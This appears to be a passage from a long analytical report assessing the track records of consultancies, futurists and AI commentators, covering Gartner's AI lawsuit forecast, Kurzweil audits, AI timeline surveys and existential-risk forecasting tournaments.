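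Scoring either version would also require a definition of a claim, which Gartner's public material doesn't provide. The press release refers to "wrongful death incidents", but SiliconANGLE described the prediction as covering safety failures from self-driving accidents to flawed medical advice, many of which aren't fatal. If five relatives sue over one death, that could count as one claim or five. A demand that a company settles privately might not count at all. Someone would also have to decide whether poor guardrails caused each death, which could take a court years.

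Nobody appears to have published a worldwide count of such cases. The partial counts are small:

- On 2 November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of tort lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed six American product liability suits. Five were against Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and famous people, and one was against OpenAI.
- Four days later, families and individuals filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, as described in TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis*.
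- In April 2026 the law firm Edelson (2026) filed seven suits for families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

These add up to 20, including some about injuries or mental illness instead of deaths. This is a minimum because it leaves out other law firms and most other countries, but even if the real number is ten times higher, the total would be 200. If the prediction is about lawsuits against chatbot companies, it will almost certainly fail at either threshold. The total could be far higher if the prediction covers every legal claim after a death in which a car's driver-assistance system or a hospital's software played some part, but no one has counted those claims.

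Gartner was right about the direction, since even this incomplete count more than tripled in six months. It was less accurate about the cause. It warned on its web page about the predictions that "black box" systems, whose decisions are hard to interpret, could go wrong in fields such as healthcare and finance. The best-known suits instead accuse chatbot developers of driving children to suicide or self-harm, as described in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

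The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of AI's danger. *Suicides, Settlements and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, predicts more cases, partly because law firms are building practices around them and advertising for clients. That could raise the number of claims even if the number of deaths doesn't change, and a lawsuit is only an allegation until a court decides it.

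### Selling advice alongside the warning

At the Orlando conference, Gartner advised companies to "create contingency funds for damaging AI incidents". On 2 April 2026, Gartner (2026) put the 2,000 figure directly under the headline of a press release urging companies' chief lawyers to assess AI insurance. The release directed clients to a report called *AI Insurance Offers Antidote to the Fears of AI Failure*. Eleven days later, Mixides (2026) repeated the prediction and the advice for insurance trade readers in *Gartner forecasts surge in AI-related legal claims and urges stronger insurance strategies*.

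Gartner sells advice about insurance rather than insurance, and the advice was reasonable. Gartner explained in its release that insurers were increasingly excluding AI from ordinary policies, which is a good reason for any company to check its cover. The prediction adds little to that argument. Only one of the five kinds of cover Gartner described involved physical harm. The others dealt with financial losses from false information, discrimination, copyright and products that perform badly.

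Most companies can also learn very little about their own risk from a worldwide total. The 20 suits above were all against companies that develop AI. A retailer or hospital deciding how much insurance to buy would need to know how often organizations like it face claims and how much those claims cost.

Gartner puts recommendations beside many of its predictions. In its list for 2027 and beyond, Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030, 80% of organizations with public-facing AI will have suffered attacks that deliberately run up their AI bills. It recommends that they monitor AI costs for signs of a security problem. Selling advice about a predicted problem doesn't make the prediction false, but it is a reason to ask what the prediction is based on. Gartner has not publicly shown how it arrived at either of its "death by AI" numbers.

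### The metaverse forecasts

Some older consultancy predictions have now reached their target dates. In February 2022, when companies were investing heavily in shared virtual worlds, Gartner (2022) predicted that 25% of people, or about two billion, would spend at least an hour a day in "the metaverse" by 2026. It also expected 30% of the world's organizations to have products and services ready for it by then.

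Gartner defined the metaverse as a persistent, shared virtual space and expected activities such as classes and shopping to move there from separate websites. No such space has close to two billion daily users, so on this reading the forecast has failed.

Looser readings are possible because Gartner also said that people could enter the metaverse on any device. In a collection published by the consulting firm McKinsey (2022), the investor Matt Ball said that hundreds of millions of people were already connecting to "these environments" every day. John Hanke, head of the games company Niantic, described the metaverse as a continuation of technology such as Instagram and email. If an hour on Instagram counts, Gartner's prediction was probably true when it was made. Yosuke Matsuda, president of the games company Square Enix, said his company was trying not to define the word too rigidly. A loose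 definition may be useful for designing games, but it makes a forecast about the metaverse almost impossible to score.

Gartner's advice was better than its forecast. The firm warned companies against investing heavily in any particular metaverse because nobody yet knew which investments would last. A client who ignored the 25% forecast and followed the advice would have lost little.

McKinsey was less cautious, writing that the metaverse had the potential to generate "up to $5 trillion in value by 2030", more than Japan's yearly output, and was "too big for companies to ignore". Taken literally, this forecast could hardly be wrong. "Up to" sets no minimum, so a value of $10 billion would be consistent with it, and so would zero, because McKinsey claimed only "potential".

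Most readers would have taken McKinsey to mean that close to $5 trillion was realistic. Progress towards that is hard to measure because McKinsey's public summary doesn't define "value" or set targets for the years before 2030. It reports that metaverse investment had passed $120 billion in 2022, up from $57 billion in 2021. But investment reflects what investors hoped to earn, and can't show that the metaverse was producing anything of value. By October 2025, none of Gartner's ten main predictions mentioned the metaverse.

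Consultancies' metaverse forecasts overestimated how quickly people would adopt the technology, whereas most forecasters have underestimated AI's progress. Those metaverse forecasts are therefore a reason to distrust large round numbers from consultancies, but they are weak evidence that AI will disappoint.

### How the firms grade themselves

In 1997, Gartner reviewed 400 of its own "strategic planning assumptions" from 1992 and judged 71% of them correct, according to Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?* The figure ranged from 68% for business software to 73% for computer platforms and operating systems. Gartner concluded that it was striking the right balance between obvious statements and harder long-term predictions.

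The sample was large enough that, if the 400 assumptions were independent, luck would have moved the result by only about four or five percentage points in either direction. But a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were and how confident Gartner was in them. If its analysts had given each assumption a 70% chance, their calibration was excellent, but if they had presented each one as certain, their Brier score was 0.29, which is worse than they would have scored by giving every assumption a 50% chance. Gartner also decided for itself which assumptions had come true.

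Computerworld did its own check, comparing what Gartner, its competitor IDC and, to a lesser extent, Meta Group had told clients in the early and mid-1990s with the state of the industry in 1998. The firms had done very well on established subjects such as mainframe computers and data storage, but worse on new or fast-changing technology. For example, IDC expected shipments of Novell's NetWare server software to grow by 25% in 1997, but they fell by 9.4%. Gartner did better when it told clients in 1996 that network computers, a cheap alternative to PCs, would not become popular with most office workers.

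The firms had the most trouble predicting large, sudden events, including the rise of the World Wide Web and the Asian financial crisis. An AI catastrophe would also be a large event involving a new technology, so a consultancy's accuracy on routine computing questions would be weak evidence for its predictions of a catastrophe.

Computerworld found many of the predictions difficult to grade, and pointed out that a firm can be right every time by "stating the obvious in carefully general terms". In 1996, for example, Gartner warned that more than half the vendors in the market would close or be taken over within five years. A client who believed this still wouldn't know which vendors to avoid.

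Forrester publishes a review of its predictions each year. For 2025 it discussed four hits and two misses.

| Prediction for 2025 | Forrester's grade | Forrester's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The US will not ban TikTok, and its owner will not sell the US business | Hit | Neither had happened by autumn, though a sale was reportedly in the works |
| Three in four companies that build ambitious AI agent systems on their own will fail | Hit | An MIT report that 95% of organizations investing in generative AI were getting no return |
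| Starlink will double its satellite internet customers to 6 million | Hit | It had more than 6 million by early June |
| Fewer than 20% of companies will bet on letting the product itself attract customers | Hit | The share naming this as a top marketing priority fell from 25% to 13% in Forrester's survey |
| 30% more heads of IT at large firms will take charge of the chief data officer | Miss | The share of data officers reporting to the head of IT fell |
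| Big cloud companies will miss their emissions goals but improve on the previous year | Miss | They missed the goals and did not improve |

Forrester's Starlink prediction was a clear success, though calling it a "bold call" is generous. The number of subscribers had also doubled the year before, so anyone who extended the trend would have predicted the same thing. The grade for the AI agents prediction is much less convincing, because the MIT figure covered returns on all generative AI and Forrester only estimated that agents were "in the same ballpark". Forrester also graded its TikTok prediction with more than two months of the year left.

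Forrester graded its misses strictly. It could have claimed half a point for predicting that cloud companies would miss their emissions goals. Its prediction that "30% more" data officers would report to the head of IT was ambiguous as well as wrong. Forrester says it expected the share to almost double from 39%, which fits a rise of 30 percentage points, to 69%, but most readers would take "30% more" to mean a rise to about 51%.

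Forrester's four hits out of six cover only part of its record, so they don't establish a 67% accuracy rate. It publishes a series of prediction reports each year and described these six as only some of the results. To calculate a rate, an outsider would need the complete list and a consistent rule for grading it.

Critics' lists of failures have the same weakness. Tech Monitor recalls that in 2011 IDC predicted Microsoft's Windows Phone would overtake Apple's iOS by 2016, but Windows Phone had less than 1% of the market that year. It also recalls that in early 2009 Gartner forecast the sharpest fall in PC sales in history, then later that year reported the strongest growth in seven years. These mistakes are embarrassing, but Tech Monitor picked the forecasts because they were wrong.

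When Tech Monitor asked about accuracy, Gartner pointed to its "rigorous" peer review and its documented criteria for evaluating products and vendors. Peer review can catch a weak argument before publication, but it can't establish how often the firm's predictions will come true. Greg Morley, head of IT at the British property services company United Living, had not bought any of the big firms' reports in five years, but he told Tech Monitor that he would gladly subscribe to an independent review of their predictions.

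### Predictions as prompts for planning

The firms can reasonably say that they make these predictions to get clients thinking about what might happen. Gartner presented its list in Orlando as a "call to action" for heads of IT. Murphy told Tech Monitor that nobody running an IT department should rely on analysts' predictions alone. A company that reads about "death by AI" lawsuits might test how its customer service chatbot responds to someone who is suicidal, which would be worth doing whether there are 20 such lawsuits or 2,000.

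Some clients use predictions this way. One head of IT who subscribed to Gartner's research told Tech Monitor that predictions gave useful background on broad trends but were never specific enough to plan from. Morley said a prediction might occasionally strengthen the business case for a project. This second use is riskier, because an untested number can make a decision look better supported than it is.

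The defence also implies that the numbers are unnecessary, since a prompt to check a chatbot doesn't need a threshold or a deadline. If accuracy isn't the purpose, the figure of 2,000 is no evidence of how many claims there will be. Gartner can fairly ask clients to treat the prediction as a prompt, but then it shouldn't use the figure to make insurance seem urgent.

Murphy also appealed to research on forecasting but overstated it. She told Tech Monitor that forecasts improve when a group is larger and its members understand less about the subject. Larger groups often do forecast better, but the undergraduates in Tetlock's study, who knew least, did far worse than the experts.

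Surveys are usually better evidence than the firms' predictions, because they measure something that already exists. In a Gartner survey of 200 senior executives at the start of 2025, 79% said their organizations had faced problems with disinformation in the previous three years, but only 38% had ways of dealing with them. The finding is useful, though the sample was small and executives may define disinformation differently. Forrester's surveys were good enough to show that its own prediction about data officers was wrong.

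Surveys of what executives expect are much weaker evidence about the future. McKinsey found in 2022 that 95% of business leaders expected the metaverse to benefit their industry within five to ten years, and a quarter of senior executives expected it to bring in more than 15% of corporate revenue within five years. Those answers measured enthusiasm at the time. Gartner (2026) reported in November that two AI-related risks, choosing the wrong AI strategy and losing ground to competitors that use AI, had entered the top five in its quarterly survey of emerging business risks. This is evidence of what worries companies, but it is almost no evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

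## What independent checks of futurists and public AI commentators have found

Gartner and Forrester grade their own predictions, as do many futurists. Some of the futurists' predictions are old enough for outsiders to check, and the outsiders reach very different verdicts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has long argued that computers will overtake human intelligence, has claimed that 86% of his predictions came true, while Luu puts the figure at 7%. Much of the gap comes from what each of them counted and how strictly they read it.

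### Turning old books into a hit rate

A check of someone's track record has to start with everything they predicted, or at least a sample that wasn't chosen for its hits. Arb Research, the firm of Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, tried this for the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky commissioned the work in 2022, when he helped run the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, and he describes the method in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Arb ignored the writers' fiction, gathered 475 files containing about a third of their non-fiction, and pulled out every prediction it could find.

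Karnofsky picked these science fiction writers because they became famous for entertaining stories, not for accurate predictions. The precaution is sensible but imperfect, since readers may have forgotten other writers whose ideas about the future turned out to be wrong.

An auditor has to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true. Kurzweil was half right if these count as two predictions, but wrong if they count as one. When statements are counted separately, a forecaster who follows every bold claim with a safe one is unlikely to score below 50%.

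Even the number of predictions in a short text is uncertain. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked AI models to extract the predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov. Across repeated runs, GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions, and a newer model, o1, found between 12 and 17. In a run Spicer considered typical, the AI found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb.

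Old predictions also tend to lack dates. Where one of the three writers gave no deadline, Arb usually used the average time span of that writer's dated predictions, so many verdicts depend on a deadline the writer never set. Vague wording causes similar problems. Luu found that Arb had marked one passage "unambiguously right" although it was a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Luu would have left it out because nothing could have proved it wrong.

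Arb's graders also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 ("prescient, no trend to go off"). That wording may have biased the ratings, since people rarely call a wrong prediction prescient. Clarke's harder predictions did come true more often than his predictions as a whole (58% against 47%), the opposite of what we would expect if the ratings measured difficulty. But only 24 of the harder ones had a clear result, so this could easily be chance.

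### Four grades for Kurzweil

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described the world of 2009 in detail. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the researcher Stuart Armstrong divided the description into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. A second group, from the website Youtopia, assessed them separately.

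| Who graded | What they graded | Share counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | Predictions for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | Predictions for 2009 | 30% |
| Luu | 59 predictions from a Wikipedia list | 7% |

Kurzweil's figure includes 12 predictions that were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two late, and would be 78% without them. The two groups of volunteers differed by 12 percentage points, which is a good reason to use several judges and publish all their ratings.

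Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who was very bad at assessing himself. He argued that even 30% accuracy was much better than chance, because the predictions were so specific. Readers asked how he could know what chance would produce, and nobody had a good answer. Luu adds that the predictions Kurzweil got right tended to be dull. For example, Kurzweil predicted that cochlear implants, which were already spreading in 1999, would be in wide use by 2019.

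Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse. Karnofsky reports that in a 2020 follow-up, 52% of the volunteers' ratings were flatly "false" and only 12% were "true". Luu objects that pooling the ratings doesn't give the share of predictions that came true, particularly because volunteers could skip questions. He averaged the ratings for each prediction instead, and only three of the 105 rounded to "true".

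Luu is right about the first method, but his own, which averages the ratings for each prediction, has a different bias. On a five-point scale, a few dissenting votes will pull the average away from either end. His method also counts only 32 of the 105 predictions as "false", although more than half of the individual ratings were "false". If we use the most common rating for each prediction instead, about 14 are true. The same survey can therefore support a figure of 3% or 13% for the share of predictions that were true.

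Luu's audit used the Wikipedia list because Kurzweil's business partner, Peter Diamandis, had cited it to support the 86% figure. Luu counted four hits among 59 predictions, or seven among 62 with borderline cases included. This is strong evidence against the 86% claim, but the list left out many of Kurzweil's predictions. It omitted his failed prediction that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019 and his correct prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000.

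The other futurists Luu graded did about as badly. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%, while several others were too vague to score. Luu found that most of them applied one or two big ideas to everything and had only shallow knowledge of the subjects they discussed. This resembles Tetlock's description of hedgehogs, although Luu says he read other people's evaluations only after finishing nearly all of his own.

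For contrast, Luu looked at people with better records, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his nine predictions right, and Bryan Caplan, who has won all 23 of his settled bets. Luu chose them because he remembered them as accurate, and he admits that this could bias the comparison. Caplan's record comes mostly from betting against rash claims. Luu points out that this approach will never predict a big change until the change is already very likely. Someone who used it on AI could have a perfect record until something unprecedented happened.

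### Karnofsky's "fine" and Luu's objections

Arb's results for the three science fiction writers look much better than Luu's for the futurists. The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky left out ambiguous predictions and near misses, and the last column shows the effect of counting them as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if the unclear ones were wrong |
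|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine". He was most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He thought much less of Heinlein, who predicted both that medicine would conquer the common cold and that people would still be looking for a cure, so one of the two predictions had to be right.

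Luu objects that near misses should count as wrong. Counting every unclear prediction as wrong would lower the rates by less than ten points, which is too little to explain the gap between Asimov's 44% and Kurzweil's 7%. Luu's stricter reading of vague predictions probably explains more of the gap. Some of it may also reflect a real difference in accuracy, because the two audits cover different people.

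Karnofsky had a stake in the answer because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to know whether such forecasts deserve attention. He thinks recent AI forecasts should do better than the science fiction writers' casual ones, since they draw on surveys, long reports and training in calibration. Luu replies that stating probabilities helps only if they come from real knowledge. One report Karnofsky relied on put the chance of AI transforming the world by 2100 between 34%, if computers stopped improving, and 88%, if computing power were free and unlimited. Luu complains that the report's estimate of how much computers would improve came from someone who wasn't a specialist in computer hardware.

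This is a fair criticism of the method, though those two cases are so extreme that a wide range is unsurprising. Luu also suspected that Karnofsky was exaggerating how soon powerful AI would arrive. AI has since mostly progressed faster than forecasters expected, so events have not yet supported that suspicion.

Karnofsky distinguishes being overconfident from having nothing to offer. About 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were right. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, interprets the book as expressing 90–95% confidence. If so, its Brier score would be between 0.45 and 0.50, about twice as bad as giving every forecast a 50% chance. Yet a reader in the 1960s who ignored that confidence and treated the forecasts as things with a fair chance of happening could have learned a good deal.

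### Predictions of when human-level AI would arrive

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied a database of 257 predictions about AI from publications going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI as capable as a person, most often 15 to 25 years away. They also tested the popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

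The paper's most quotable finding, that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to how Armstrong and Sotala had built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and both agreed. Sotala (2016), in a piece also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that there had been a misunderstanding about what his codes for the data meant. By then the finding had been public for four years, and Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had repeated it in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

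The correction leaves open whether AI experts know more than anyone else, so people who still cite the paper to show that they don't are mistaken. Sotala noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data. Few commentators' self-assessments can be checked this way.

The habit of placing AI a fixed distance away can also make a group look more accurate than it is. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school essay. Six milestones had arrived earlier than the median prediction and six were late. He then graded a 2022 survey that asked the same questions. Nine milestones had come earlier than predicted and none later, and the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. They also expected AI to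 take until 2027 to play poker at a level it had already reached in 2019.

Alexander suspects that many researchers were just giving a number of years that sounded reasonable. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical predicted date moved back by three years. Someone who always says "in about six years" will look accurate if asked in 2016 about something that happens in 2022, but not if asked again in 2022. Only about 6% of the second group had also answered the first survey, so this is better evidence about the profession than about individuals. It is also a reason not to trust anyone because of one good batch of predictions.

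### The dispute over deferring to Yudkowsky

Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, published his critique of Yudkowsky in 2022, soon after Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI and die. Without assessing the arguments for that conclusion, Garfinkel asked whether people who couldn't judge them for themselves should adopt Yudkowsky's estimate. He thought many were giving it too much weight.

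Garfinkel's clearest examples were old. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive suddenly by about 2010 and, by default, to wipe out humanity. In 2001, he hoped that his small group would build an AI able to improve itself past human level. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online collection, quotes his guess that this would happen between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel also criticized Yudkowsky's view, from a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, that a small team might make a sudden leap in AI without enormous computing power.

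Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first two predictions, and he had publicly disowned his views from that period long before Garfinkel wrote, so these predictions are weaker evidence about his judgement today. They still have some relevance because the nanotechnology prediction has the same outline as his later one about AI. In both, a new technology arrives abruptly and kills everyone unless somebody prevents it.

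In the argument under Jotto999's post, one defender replied that Yudkowsky doesn't claim he can predict near-term advances in AI, and that critics were singling him out although very few people in the field make forecasts that can be scored. A critic answered that Yudkowsky tells people he anticipates events well while avoiding forecasts that could be checked. The complaint about a double standard is fair, but it is a reason to score more people, and anyone who claims credit for foresight should expect others to ask for a full list of their predictions.

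Yudkowsky has one clear success in a dispute about AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) credits him with a hit for his bet with Paul Christiano on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. "Hit" makes his forecast sound more confident than it was. He had put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano at about 8%. At 16%, his Brier score would be 0.71 against Christiano's 0.85, which is better but still bad. He also came closer than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who said 2.3%.

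His defenders can also point out that he took AI danger seriously when hardly anyone else did, and many leading researchers now share some of his concern. He deserves some credit for judging which subject would matter. But we can't infer from that whether the right probability of catastrophe is 10% or 95%, and Garfinkel was warning people not to adopt the second figure from him.

### Hinton on radiologists

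In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, an increase of 17.3%, and a 2025 article that the Ledger cites describes a significant shortage. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, compiled in 2026, also describes radiology as short of staff and using AI as an aid.

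Ten years later, his advice looks bad. Hospitals that are short of radiologists now would have even fewer if medical schools had followed it. The technical half of his prediction, that deep learning would "do better" than radiologists, is harder to grade because the Ledger's rule is based on how many radiologists there are. A program could read scans more accurately than a person while hospitals kept hiring radiologists, for instance because doctors were ordering more scans or radiologists also do other work. Grading that half would require comparing radiologists and programs on the same scans.

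Hinton's mistake is evidence that he misjudged how quickly a technical advance would change a profession and was far too sure of himself. Both are relevant to anything he now says about AI and jobs. His 10–20% estimate for AI catastrophe is a different sort of claim, and a much less confident one.

### Marcus on mathematics

Gary Marcus made the opposite mistake when he called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast about AI in mathematics "pure fantasy". AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad that same month. Todd reports that AI has since seemingly solved the Navier–Stokes problem and has solved hundreds of other important open problems.

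Taken as a forecast, "pure fantasy" means a probability close to zero. If Marcus meant 1%, his Brier score would be 0.98, almost the worst possible. To grade him fully, we would need the exact wording and deadline of Schmidt's forecast, since Marcus might have been objecting to the schedule or to the whole idea. But his wording, like Hinton's "completely obvious", left no room for doubt.

The mistake should lower our trust in Marcus's judgements about what AI won't be able to do. It shouldn't count as a failed reassurance about safety, because a commentator can doubt AI's abilities and still think it dangerous. Marcus has called for AI regulation and worries about harm from unreliable systems.

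Hinton and Marcus are each in this position because somebody remembered a remark they made. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who is also sceptical of many claims about AI, has made himself much easier to assess. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. A year later he began grading them annually, starting with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). He grades his own work, but anyone can check the grades because he fixed the predictions and dates in advance.

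### Why a list of failures has no accuracy rate

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions sorts its entries into "open" and "closed (falsified)". It has no category for predictions that come true, so every settled prediction in it is a failure, however good the forecasters were. For example, Nick Bostrom's 1998 case for expecting superhuman AI by 2033 is listed as open. If superhuman AI arrives by then, the entry will have to be removed or stay "open" forever.

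An accuracy rate is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and misses. The Archive's first 19 entries include 17 misses, but the list doesn't show how many predictions the same people made in total, so those could be 17 out of 20 or 17 out of 2,000. Garfinkel's examples and any list of Kurzweil's successes have the same limitation.

The Archive also records some statements as firmer predictions than they were. Mark Zuckerberg described "one of our goals" for the next five to ten years, which is an ambition more than a prediction. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". The Archive gave this claim a 2021 deadline and marked it false.

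Those first 19 entries are all forecasts that AI would achieve or change something, so a reader could easily conclude that bold claims about AI always fail. Someone could also compile an equally embarrassing list of mistaken dismissals of AI, with Marcus's near the top, that would lead readers to conclude AI always beats expectations.

AI Forecast Ledger is better designed, because it records hits and explains how it grades each forecast. It reports that one of five settled forecasts came true. Even if those five were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%, and they aren't random, because the site picks "the loudest public predictions". All five were also forecasts that AI would do something by a certain date, so they can't be used to judge whether sceptics are more reliable. The site lists a sceptical forecast from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that human-level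 AI was about a decade away, but it is still pending.

### What a missed date says about catastrophe

A prediction of AI catastrophe usually combines a claim about when very capable AI will arrive with a claim about what it will do. A missed date is mainly evidence against the first claim. If someone predicted superhuman AI by 2010, their prediction of superhuman AI by 2030 deserves less trust, and so does their prediction of any catastrophe on that schedule. The same person could still be right that such a system would be hard to control whenever it arrived. One side's bad timing also doesn't show that the other side's timing is right, since forecasters have lately tended to expect AI advances later than they happened.

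Some misses bear more directly on the argument for catastrophe. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought a small team might leap ahead of everyone else, but the most capable AI has so far come from very large companies that follow each other closely. This doesn't prove that a sudden leap is impossible, but it counts for more than the radiology mistake because it concerns how the disaster would happen. Similarly, if someone's only reason for calling AI safe is that it will never do original mathematics, the results of 2026 have removed that reason. Those results don't weaken the argument that AI is safe because engineers can reliably control it.

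Earlier predictions of catastrophe are closer to AI risk claims than predictions about jobs are. Luu looked briefly and informally at pessimistic futurists and found them no more accurate than optimistic ones. His main example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve during the 1970s whatever anyone did, but they did not. Ehrlich is one famous failure, and choosing him as an example has the same problem as the Archive. But his case shows that an expert can be certain of a catastrophe in a neighbouring field and be wrong about whether it will happen at all.

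Listeners can also check how a forecaster responds when a predicted date passes. Ehrlich changed "the 1970s" to "the 1970s and 1980s" in his text, and eventually denied having made predictions. Kurzweil similarly postponed the date by which he expected medicine to add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. In 2001 he expected this within ten years, and by 2016 he expected it by 2029, so over 15 years the date became 18 years later. Steve Yegge, by contrast, read Luu's review of his predictions and complained that people had scored him too generously.

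## What can be tested when the catastrophe itself cannot be scored

Missed dates and failed forecasts about jobs can damage a commentator's credibility, but they don't show how likely an AI catastrophe is. People who have studied the question disagree widely. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median estimates of superforecasters and about 30 AI experts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament defined a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as AI reducing the population below 5,000.

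| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's view.

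Part of the disagreement was about timing. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. That narrowed the gap from about ninefold to sixfold. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%, so the superforecasters seem to have thought much of the danger would come after 2100.

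One way to choose between the groups is to check whether the more accurate forecasters saw more risk or less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasters' short-term accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so neither group can claim that the tournament's best forecasters agreed with it.

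But the result doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging AI risk. With only 38 questions, luck could have greatly affected each person's score. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.25, but luck accounts for 70% of the variation in scores. The observed correlation would then average about 0.14. With 169 participants, it would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a study like this would miss the connection more often than not.

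The groups were also too similar in accuracy for us to conclude much from their scores. And the questions they were scored on, such as the price of hydrogen, were very different from the one about extinction. The results due in 2030 should make the scores more reliable, but they won't remove that difference.

### How little a quiet decade changes the odds

Suppose one commentator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% a year and another puts it at 0.5%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, on the first estimate and 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%, on the second. If those ten years pass without one, the odds of the 5% estimate against the 0.5% estimate fall to 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, of what they were.

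A listener who started out thinking the two views equally likely would now give the 5% view a 39% chance of being right. It would take about 65 years without a catastrophe for the odds against that view to reach 20 to 1.

The tournament's estimates are even harder to separate by survival alone, because both groups thought extinction was unlikely. If humanity survives to the end of 2030, the odds of the experts' view against the superforecasters' view will be multiplied by 0.9998. If it survives to 2100, the factor will be 0.97, still too close to 1 to show which group was more accurate.

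Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to stay small until AI becomes much more capable and then rise sharply, so they and the sceptics both expect the early years to be quiet.

A confident prediction with a near deadline is much easier to test. Suppose one forecaster is 99% sure that AI will kill at least a million people by the end of 2027, and another puts the chance at 5%. If the date passes without such an event, the odds favoring the confident view fall by a factor of about 95, because the confident forecaster gave that outcome a 1% chance and the other gave it 95%. A listener who had thought the confident forecaster nine times as likely to be right would now give that view only about a 9% chance.

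A reassuring prediction with a deadline can fail just as badly. If someone is 99% sure that no AI error will cut off power to a million people before 2029, one such blackout could come close to refuting them.

### Looking for cruxes

Because survival is such weak evidence, researchers have looked for cruxes, which are questions that can be answered sooner and whose answers would change at least one side's mind. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 people together for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work jointly to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the results.

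Half the participants were "concerned" about AI and half were "sceptical". The concerned group consisted of domain experts, and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups read, made forecasts and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even the concerned group's small shift was partly due to outside events, as three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

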